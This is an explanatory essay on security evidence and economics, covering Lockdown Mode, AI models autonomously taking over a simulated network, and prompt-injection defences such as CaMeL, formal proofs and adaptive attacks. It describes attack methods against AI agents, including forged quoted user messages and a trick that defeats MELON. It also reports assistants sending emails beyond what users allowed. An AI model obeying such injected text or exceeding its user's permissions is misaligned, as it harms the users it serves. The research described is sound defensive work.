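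- **Messages:** the phone blocks most kinds of attachment and doesn't display previews of links.
- **Web browsing:** the browser turns off some complex technologies, so some sites load slowly or don't work properly.
- **Calls:** FaceTime blocks incoming calls from people the owner hasn't recently called.
- **Cables:** a locked phone won't connect to a computer or accessory.
- **Management:** nobody can install the configuration profiles that employers and schools use to control phones.

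The restrictions on messages address the weakness that Matthew Green complained about in 2021, that iMessage processed complicated data from strangers.

In March 2026 Apple told TechCrunch that it was "not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attacks" on a device in Lockdown Mode. Mercenary spyware is spyware that companies sell to governments. MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026) reports that Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, the head of Amnesty International's security lab, had also seen no evidence of a successful attack. Particle.news' *Apple Says No Devices in Lockdown Mode Have Been Hacked* reports that the research group Citizen Lab documented cases in which the mode blocked the spyware programs Pegasus and Predator. Google's researchers found that some spyware stops trying to infect a phone when it detects the mode.

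MacTrast's headline is a stronger claim than Apple's, because "none known" is weaker than "none". Spyware makers design their products to leave few traces, and most phones never reach an expert who could find them. If twenty attacks on phones in Lockdown Mode had succeeded and investigators had a 5% chance of discovering each one, the chance that they would have discovered none would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Apple's statement also doesn't cover other attackers, such as an intelligence agency that builds its own tools or a relative who knows the passcode.

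The lack of known cases is still fairly good evidence that Lockdown Mode helps, because the same investigators have found spyware on other iPhones. If, to use invented figures, 5% of the people at risk used the mode and it did nothing, the chance that none of 100 known infections would be on their phones is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The evidence is much weaker if very few people at risk use the mode, and those who do may also be more careful in other ways.

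When spyware stops running because it detects Lockdown Mode, the phone's owner benefits, but researchers learn little about how strong the mode is. The spyware's makers may have no exploit that works against it, or they may have one and not want to risk its discovery on a phone whose owner is probably alert and may know an expert. If Lockdown Mode became common, they would have more reason to attack it.

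A journalist who investigates governments can reasonably put up with broken websites and missing attachments. Pegasus costs too much to ever be used on most people, so for them the daily inconvenience probably outweighs the benefit.

### What an attack costs

When Apple announced Lockdown Mode, Fortune (2022) quoted a spyware expert in Toronto who predicted that it would "increase costs for spyware firms". Gaynor and Green judge defences by the same standard. In symbols, an attacker who wants money will go ahead only if

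pV > C,

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and C is the cost of the attack. A defence can help by lowering p or by raising C.

Google's figures are consistent with this. Bots that try leaked passwords cost almost nothing per account, and Google faces hundreds of thousands of hijacking attempts a day, most of them from bots. Criminals who break into one chosen account charged about $750 in 2019, and Thomas and Moscicki estimated that only one user in a million faced them. The price can't fully explain why these attacks are so rare, since few people have an enemy who would want to hire a hacker at all. Once hired, the attackers kept trying for a month or more if the first fraudulent email failed.

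Attacker cost is an attractive measure of security because it is a number testers can investigate, though a test can prove only an upper limit. If testers break in for $10,000, someone else may know how to do it for $500. The cost can also fall sharply even if the defender changes nothing.

The UK's AI Security Institute demonstrated such a fall on 1 December 2026. The institute builds simulated company networks to test how well AI models can attack them. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than the earlier ones, and the institute did not plant a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete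 the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of its 12 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the other, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

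The conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't apply to the public versions. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Twelve successes in twelve runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra was reliable under these conditions. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But all the runs were on a single network, so they don't show how it would do on others.

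*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It also scored only 52% on tasks that involve avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A company with good monitoring might therefore have caught the intruder that took over Zero Energy.

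If a skilled person needed three weeks, or 120 hours, to break into a similar network at $100 an hour, the attack would cost $12,000. Someone who expected to make $5,000 from a small company would attack it for $168 but not for $12,000. Many small organisations with weak security have few intrusions because they aren't worth a skilled attacker's time. Cheap automated attacks would remove that protection.

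Criminals can't simply buy the $168 attack, because they would first have to get around the public model's safeguards. But they can use other models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes attackers' lower costs largely to ready-made hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models. These attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

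AI-assisted attacks can increase without an equal increase in attacks overall, since some criminals may only have changed their tools. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that experts were not yet seeing exploitation rise as fast as the number of flaws being found. The agency's head, Richard Horne, expected that to change because attackers could now find and use long-tolerated flaws on a much larger scale.

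### Which protections need attackers' time to be expensive

Some protections work mainly because getting past them takes a person many hours, while others would work about as well against an attacker with unlimited free labour.

| Protection | What stops the attacker | Effect of very cheap labour |
|---|---|---|
| A complicated or obscure network | The time it takes to explore | Mostly lost |
| A known flaw that is hard to exploit | The skill and time an exploit takes | Mostly lost |
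| Being a small target | More profitable victims elsewhere | Mostly lost |
| A code sent by text message | The need to fool the victim during the sign-in | Weaker |
| Monitoring | The risk that someone notices and responds | Depends on how well the attacker can hide |
| A security key | A reply for the wrong address doesn't work | Little change |
| A feature that is switched off | There is nothing to send data to | Little change |
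| A backup disk in a drawer | The attacker can't reach it | Little change |

Text-message codes offer intermediate protection because a targeted attacker often has to write a convincing email, keep up the deception and use the code in time. A language model can do this for thousands of victims at once. Attacks of the kind Google classed as targeted, 24% of which got past texted codes, could become as common as ordinary phishing. A security key would still not give a fake page a usable reply, however well the email was written.

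Encryption also depends on the attacker's costs, but with an enormous margin. If guessing keys became 1,000 times cheaper, a 128-bit key would be about as hard to guess as a 118-bit key is now, which is still far out of reach. A similar fall in the price of labour would make three working weeks cost about as much as seven minutes of work does now.

None of the protections in the last three rows is absolute. A security key doesn't help if malicious software takes over the computer after its owner has signed in. Lockdown Mode puts some of the phone's code out of an attacker's reach, but AI models can search the remaining code for flaws, as they did with Firefox. If searches took less effort, spyware makers could also replace a lost exploit more easily, so they might be less reluctant to use one on a phone in Lockdown Mode.

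*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. A company that relies on attacks being expensive could start by using the best model it can get to attack a copy of its network, and recording how much each successful attack cost. It would have to repeat the test whenever a better model came out. Anyone who had tested Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol alone, for example, would have concluded that AI models couldn't break into it.

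## Experiments and proofs on AI agents that read untrusted text

Defences for AI agents are as easy to overrate as defences for networks. Researchers usually test a defence by running a fixed set of prompt injections, texts that try to make the agent serve an attacker, and counting how many succeed. But attackers who know the defence can write more effective injections. Some researchers therefore build agents whose structure limits what injected text can do, instead of relying on the model to resist it.

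### How a benchmark counts attacks

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, gives an agent simulated tools, such as a bank account or an inbox, and two tasks. The user's task might be to pay a bill, while the attacker's, hidden in a file the agent has to read, might be to send money to another account. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) defines the two main scores. The attack success rate is the percentage of trials in which the agent completes the attacker's task, and utility under attack is the percentage in which it completes the user's.

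The banking part of AgentDojo pairs 16 user tasks with 9 attacker tasks, for 144 combinations. *The Same Zero* (2026) tried four styles of attack on each combination, or 576 trials per defence, using DeepSeek-chat as the model.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Stronger instructions in the prompt | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| The paper's own defence | 0.5% | 79.7% |
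| Tool filter | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The tool filter, which removes tools the agent doesn't seem to need, stopped every attack, but the agent then failed three quarters of the users' tasks. An attack success rate means little without the share of tasks completed. In the first row, these attacks failed more than 95% of the time against an agent with no defence, so a defence could score well on them while adding very little protection.

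AgentDojo also misses some cases in which the agent obeys the attacker. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that the benchmark checks the state of the whole task, so it counts an attack as failed if the agent makes the call the attacker wanted but hasn't yet loaded the data to be stolen.

A fixed set of attacks written beforehand would expose a gap in a particular defence only by luck, whereas someone who read the defence's code could target the gap directly. For example, the defence in *The Same Zero* checked where an agent was sending things by reading fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". AgentDojo's email tool names its fields "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", which weren't on the defence's list.

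### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the attack against the particular defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve recent defences this way. In their most successful automated attacks, a language model proposed attack texts, a program scored how close each had come to working, and the model used the scores to write better ones. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences.

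| Kind of defence | Result of the best automated attack |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training the model to resist | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| A separate program that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden test the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel: above 80%; MELON: 95% |

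AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Most of the twelve defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, guard against users who ask for forbidden content, not against prompt injection.

The successful attacks show why the defences failed. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. One attack got around this by presenting the malicious task as a step the agent had to finish before it could carry out the request, so repeating the request didn't help. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from injected text. Attackers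 who knew how MELON worked added a line telling the agent to ignore the injected instructions if it was only summarising. Even attackers who didn't know succeeded 76% of the time.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. A defence that forces an attacker to search for a day may still deter someone who would gain only $50. The researchers accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. Their percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because they tested different defences on different benchmarks. But all twelve defences depend on how a trained model responds to text that the attacker chooses, and the attackers learned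 to manipulate those responses.

### Newer models, and how many attempts they face

AI companies now publish attack success rates for their own models, and some are very low. The rates are hard to compare because the companies count different things and allow the attacker different numbers of attempts.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, with safeguards | 1.4% of attacks | 100 per scenario |
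| Claude Opus 4.6 | Without safeguards | 17.8% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Without safeguards | 78.6% | 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | With safeguards | 57.1% | 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, without safeguards | 31.5% | Rate per attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 0.5% | Rate per attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% | 15 |

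Anthropic calculated the Opus 4.5 figure by dividing the number of successful attacks by all the attacks the model encountered. The share of scenarios in which an attacker got through within 100 tries could be much higher. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, as well as the browser figures for Opus 4.8, which it took from Anthropic's May 2026 account of that model. The last two rows come from The Decoder's coverage of a test by the security firm Gray Swan.

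The number of attempts matters because small chances add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An attacker can send more emails with almost no effort, so even a low success rate per attempt may matter. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.5%, the rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards, it is about 39%.

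But real attempts are not independent. If they were, an attacker who succeeds 17.8% of the time would have a 98% chance of getting into Opus 4.6 within 20 attempts, and would be almost certain to get in within 200. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt works 10% of the time in one tenth of scenarios and never works in the rest. The average is again 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has got through in only about 10% of scenarios. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than either calculation predicts.

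Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did better still in the browser. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. This is a large improvement on models from a year earlier, but 129 scenarios don't prove that the true rate is zero. If attackers could succeed in 2.3% of such scenarios, a sample of 129 would still contain no successes about 5% of the time. Anthropic reports that the model's largest safety gains as an agent were in resisting prompt injection.

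OpenAI has published fewer results that can be compared. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for robustness to known attacks through connected services, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4, according to VentureBeat. Its failure rate was therefore 3.7%, about 18 times GPT-5.4's 0.2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed directly into the chat better than attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, the kind an email assistant faces. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

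### Emails that claim permission

Many prompt injections are instructions, but *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) studies emails that make a claim instead. For example, an email might ask the recipient to confirm a contract and say that their assistant already has permission to do so. The assistant should reply if this is true, but an attacker could write the same sentence when it is false.

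The researchers used a language model to generate 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair have the same body except for one clause. One email asserts that the assistant has permission to reply, for example under a company policy. The other only mentions that an automated reply would be fine. Neither contains typical attack phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

They then tested how well two detectors made by Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could tell the two versions of the emails apart. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral email. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Prompt Guard's AUROC was 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59.

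The test was difficult because the detectors had only the email, and nothing in an email proves whether its recipient gave permission. A person with the same information might have done no better. Still, a filter that reads only incoming text is a poor defence against this kind of attack.

An assistant has more information to use because its input also includes the user's request. The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and SecAlign, a version of it trained to resist prompt injection. Some users asked only for a summary or another reading task, while others allowed the assistant to reply. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

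| User's request | Email | Llama | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Read only | Claims permission | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies allowed | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies allowed | Claims permission | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The correct figure in the first two rows is 0%. The false claim raised Llama's rate by only about four points, so Llama made most of its mistakes by going beyond the user's request, with or without an attacker. SecAlign did worse despite its training. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training either taught it to ignore only familiar attack patterns or assumed a simpler situation in which no outside request justifies an action.

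Another drawback of SecAlign's training was that the model warned about fewer attacks. When the researchers gave Llama and SecAlign 4,300 attacks written by people and asked for a summary with warnings about anything suspicious, neither model sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%.

### From under 1% to 96.7%

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to fool with the prepared emails. Of 150 scenarios where the user hadn't authorised any reply, it sent one in a single scenario (0.67%). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second copy of the model write new attacks. After each failure, a judge explained what had gone wrong and the attacker tried again, with three separate runs of up to 15 emails per scenario. The attack succeeded in 145 of the 150 scenarios (96.7%).

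Persistence explains only part of the rise. At 0.67% per attempt, 45 independent attempts would succeed about 26% of the time. The new emails were also better from the start, and the attacker's first one worked in 61.4% of cases. The attacker's instructions recommended forging an earlier message from the user and quoting it lower in the thread. Claude identified the original email as a stranger's claim to have the user's permission, but treated the claim in the forged thread as the user's own words. Without further changes, the best emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

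The set-up favoured the attacker, who knew the assistant's standing instructions. Those instructions told the assistant to send emails when appropriate without asking the user, and any email it sent counted as a successful attack, even a harmless acknowledgement. An assistant that asked before replying to strangers would have blocked many of these attacks, and Claude might have been more suspicious of an attempt to obtain a tax return.

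The researchers also tried attacks that used only persuasion, such as a warning that delay would harm the user. These rarely worked on Claude but worked on GPT-5.2 in 79% of cases. The researchers don't treat the 79% figure as reliable, because the attacking model often broke the rules by inventing permission.

Some failures happened without an attacker. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do one thing it was allowed to do, such as updating a tracker, and one thing it wasn't, which was writing to someone outside the company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in only 6 scenarios, but GPT-5.4 did so in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user had explicitly said that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 still wrote to the outsider in 12 scenarios and the other two models in none. Giving such an instruction takes very little effort, but it helps only with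 limits the user thinks of in advance.

### What the impossibility argument leaves open

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that a fixed rule for such claims must either admit some false ones or block some true ones. Their proof compares two situations. In the first, the user really did give permission. In the second, an attacker forged it, but the agent has exactly the same information. Let p be the probability that the agent acts on this information. Because the agent can't tell the situations apart, p is the same in both, and

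P(acts on the forgery) + P(refuses the real request) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. An agent that always refuses never helps the attacker but fails every genuine user in this position, while one that always acts helps both the users and the attacker.

The proof is valid and very short, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the premise that the agent can't tell the two situations apart. The researchers say they haven't shown that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. If a trusted check reveals whether the permission is real, the agent has different information in the two cases and the theorem no longer applies. For example, an assistant could look for a quoted message in the user's sent mail, check a cryptographic signature that proves who wrote it, or ask the user.

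Each check covers only some claims. Searching the sent folder can't confirm permission that the user supposedly gave over lunch. Asking the user settles most questions but takes time, and an assistant that asks about everything saves little work. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work longer without supervision. This forecast is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't prove it or justify the "always" in the paper's title, though the word "may" in the title softens that claim.

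A human secretary who received the same email and couldn't check it would face the same dilemma. So the theorem isn't evidence that language models are especially gullible, though the experiments may be. The theorem also doesn't cover how often forgeries occur or how much harm they do, which an owner would need to know to choose between the two errors.

### CaMeL on one email task

Another approach is to arrange the agent so that the model doesn't have to recognise an attack. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues did this in 2025 with CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

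1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program. The program fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the contents came from outside.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address. The interpreter should mark the answer as coming from outside too, because it came from the email.
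4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the rule for sending mail. If the address is one the user trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user for approval.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to send the attacker a tax return. The planning model never reads the email, and the program has no line that opens tax returns, so the return isn't sent. The quarantined model might follow the instruction, but *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that an injection there can change only the value of a variable.

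If the email gives the attacker's address as Bob's, the quarantined model may still return it, and the reminder would go to the attacker. Willison had proposed an agent with a planning model and a quarantined model in 2023, but without the record of where each value came from. CaMeL uses the record and the sending rule to prevent this second attack.

Users have to write and maintain such rules, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge is a burden. If the rules are too strict, users get constant approval requests, and Willison worries that people will start to say yes without reading them.

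CaMeL also completes fewer tasks. In a comparison reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw and a third system, Progent, completed 59 each, though some attacks got through Progent. The comparison comes from a rival system's paper and required adapting CaMeL's code, so it may not show CaMeL at its best. But the low completion rate is consistent with CaMeL's design, since the planner has to write the program without access to the email, and the program may not handle what the email contains.

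CaMeL and the tool filter both had zero successful attacks in tests that used fixed attacks. CaMeL's result is still better evidence, because its design gives us reason to expect that rewording an email won't add a step to its program.

### Where CaMeL's protection ends

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 108 attacks that corrupt data instead of giving instructions. The attacker adds text that imitates the marks that separate fields, so a model might, for example, mistake part of a message for the sender's name. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent, and 25.0% of the time against one that used CaMeL's two models but didn't track where values came from.

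Turning on the normal tracking should have reduced the rate greatly, but it fell only to 23.1%. The researchers found that when the quarantined model extracted a value, as in step 3 above, a software fault made the interpreter lose the mark showing that the value came from outside. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks indirect influences, stopped all the attacks. The failure resembles those in the verified systems discussed earlier, where the design was sound but the surrounding code had a fault.

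Protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a group of three such agents and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. One agent read the database, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The researchers hid in the database an instruction to email the information to an outside address.

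The first two agents treated the instruction as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent put its summary, which included the instruction, into a request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its planning model added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. Someone who saw only the 0.2% might have thought CaMeL on each agent was good enough. Agents completed fewer tasks with separate channels, but the loss was modest for the strongest models and tended to shrink as models improved.

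### A proof about withdrawing tools

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines mathematically what it means for an agent to withstand prompt injection. A very strict definition would require that nothing an attacker receives from the agent depends on the user's data. That would rule out a calendar assistant that tells people when its owner is free, since an attacker can also ask for a meeting.

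Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan, and the same monitor decides which tools each may use, but the reference agent's model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. For any agent X, let L(X) be the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by sending it messages and watching what comes out. The real agent is secure if

L(agent) ⊆ L(reference),

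meaning that prompt injection doesn't let the attacker distinguish anything that ordinary requests couldn't. Dongol calls this relative security, a narrower use of the term than the one introduced earlier.

Suppose an injected instruction makes the calendar assistant send out its owner's free hours. The assistant has obeyed an attacker, but a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same hours, so this is not a security failure under the definition. If the instruction also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the assistant is insecure, because no genuine meeting request would reveal the code.

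Suppose an agent's job is to tell people whether their guess at a secret number is right. An attacker could in principle distinguish any two numbers by guessing one of them, so the definition counts an injection that reveals the whole number at once as secure. Dongol addresses this with a stricter version, in which the reference agent's input can't depend on the secret.

The main theorem concerns a rule that Dongol calls a fence. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could use. Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarize an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her the summary. The email contains an instruction to open a web page whose address includes the number, which would send the number to the attacker. If the monitor withdraws web access just before the agent gets the email,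 the agent may still try to open the page, but the monitor will block it.

In one of Dongol's examples, the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses the ability to send messages, so an instruction injected through the email could make it send the secret first. Removing that ability between the email and the secret still exposes anything already in the agent's memory, so the only safe time to remove it is before the agent reads the email.

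Dongol proved the theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, with the help of Claude. The proofs and examples take up about 31,600 lines. The result holds for every plan and for any wording of the attack, including ones nobody has invented, which no number of trials on AgentDojo could establish. It also satisfies the stricter version of the definition. But it depends on several conditions:

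- **The plan:** trusted software fixes it before the agent reads anything untrusted. Agents whose model chooses each step as it goes are excluded.
- **The attack:** each injected instruction makes a single tool call, and the model doesn't decide whether to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's reply.
- **The attacker's view:** the attacker sees the contents and order of messages, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals.
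- **The tools:** no tool's answer depends on what the agent asked it, which excludes a search engine run by the attacker.
- **The harm:** the theorem covers leaks. An injection that deletes the user's files without revealing anything is outside it, and so are attacks on groups of agents.

The first condition excludes many of the agents people use today, including an assistant that reads a message and then decides what to do about it. An operator can take away such an assistant's tools when it opens a message, and that would probably help, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

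Dongol also tested other defences against the definition, including spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to signal that the model should not obey it. If the model may behave in the worst possible way, spotlighting fails whatever marking is used, because such a model can disregard the marking and obey the text anyway. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded over 95% of the time, which suggests that some real models come close to this worst case.

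User approval can fail too. If Alice approves one use of the email tool, an injected instruction can use that approval to send a different message before hers is sent. Having her approve the exact message limits the attacker to sending what she approved, although the timing might still reveal something.

A model of CaMeL's normal tracking passed, but only because it also refused to send the user's honest reply. It failed when the plan depended on an answer from the quarantined model. For example, a plan might send a 1 if that answer is yes and a 0 if it is no. Neither digit is secret, so the check allows both, but a manipulated answer can make the digit reveal one bit of the user's notes. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 such messages could reveal it. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to prevent this, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work.

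### What the restrictions take away

As Dongol points out, a monitor that refuses every request satisfies Dongol's definition of security. A proof of security therefore needs a separate check that the agent can still do its job. Three requests to the assistant on the home computer show how security can limit what an agent does.

| Request | Withdrawing tools before reading mail | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
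| Summarise this morning's mail | Works | Works |
| Send Bob a reminder, using the address in his last email | Fails, because the agent has to send after reading | Works, perhaps after asking the owner |
| Do whatever my accountant's latest email asks | Fails if the job needs a withdrawn tool | Fails unless the planner guessed the job in advance |

The owner can loosen the first restriction by having the monitor return the tools once the software has started a fresh session and cleared the mail from the model's memory. The assistant could then handle one message and start a task that needs web access, but it couldn't carry anything from the mail into the new session as instructions.

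Planning in advance is even harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planning model writes a complete program, with loops and branches for whatever might appear, before the agent first sees the screen. The program stops if a separate check finds signs of an attack. This approach can work for a familiar form, but nobody can write branches for every page on the web.

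*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that leaves the agent freer. The agent may read untrusted text and change its plan, but it has to act by writing programs in a restricted form of the language Scala. A compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that could send classified data somewhere it isn't allowed. This protects the data even if an attacker controls the model, as long as the compiler and the library of tools are sound. In the paper's experiments, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without these restrictions.

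Its protection is narrower, though. If the assistant has permission to delete calendar entries, an email could still cause it to delete the wrong ones, because the compiler can check that deletion is allowed but not whether the owner would want those entries deleted. The same limit applies to the third request in the table. The owner wants the accountant's email to determine what the assistant does, so a rule that blocks the email's influence also prevents the assistant from doing what the owner asked.

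In a 2025 paper on safer designs for agents, fourteen researchers from companies and universities openly accepted this trade-off. They aimed to constrain agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). The owner of an assistant that only sorts and summarises mail gives up very little. But an owner who wants the assistant to carry out the accountant's instructions has to rely partly on the model's judgement, and the evidence for that judgement is a measured rate of successful attacks, which a better attacker may raise.

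## Models and standards for deciding how much risk to accept

An owner who relies on an imperfect protection, such as a text-message code or an AI model's judgement, has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Economists have tried to turn that decision into a calculation. US government agencies require a named official to sign off on the risk.

### Annual loss expectancy

The simplest calculation is annual loss expectancy, which is the cost of one incident multiplied by the number of such incidents expected per year.

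Suppose a medical clinic loses a laptop about once every four years. It also expects a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock its files and demand payment, once every 50 years.

| Incident | Cost of one | Number per year | Annual loss expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost laptop | $8,000 | 0.25 | $2,000 |
| Ransomware | $2,000,000 | 0.02 | $40,000 |

A backup service that cut the cost of a ransomware attack to $500,000 would save the clinic an average of $30,000 a year. If the service costs $10,000 a year, the clinic should buy it.

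The clinic can count its missing laptops, but the figure of 50 years between attacks is a guess. If the true interval is 200 years, the backup service saves only $7,500 a year and isn't worth its price. Ten years of experience would hardly help the clinic decide between these intervals, because the chance of going ten years without an attack is 82% if the interval is 50 years and 95% if it is 200.

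### The Gordon-Loeb model

Annual loss expectancy is useful for judging a particular purchase, but a firm may also want to know how much to spend in total. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed a model for this. They use "vulnerability" for a probability instead of a flaw:

- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack would succeed against the firm's present defences.
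- L, the potential loss, is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attacks.
- z is the firm's extra spending on security.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack still succeeds after that spending.

The firm should choose z to minimize its total cost, z + S(z, v) × L. The model assumes that more spending always lowers S, but by less with each additional dollar.

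The table shows an example with v = 0.5, L = $1,000,000 and S = v/(az + 1), where a = 0.00001 per dollar.

| Extra spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $50,000 | 33.3% | $333,300 | $383,300 |
| $123,600 | 22.4% | $223,600 | $347,200 |
| $200,000 | 16.7% | $166,700 | $366,700 |
| $400,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $500,000 |
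| $4,900,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $4,910,000 |

The firm should stop where one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by exactly a dollar. An extra dollar reduces it by avL/(az + 1)², which is $5 at the start. Setting this equal to 1 gives

z = (√(avL) − 1) / a = (√5 − 1) / 0.00001 ≈ $123,600.

At that point the firm accepts a 22% chance that an attack succeeds. If it spent $400,000, it would be much safer, but its total cost would be the same as if it had spent nothing. Getting the chance down to 1% would cost almost five times the potential loss, and no amount of spending would get it to zero.

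Gordon and Loeb assume that no finite spending makes vulnerable information perfectly secure, so their model is not evidence that perfect security is impossible. But the model does imply that a firm should pay no more for perfect security than it expects to lose without it, which is $500,000 for the firm in the example.

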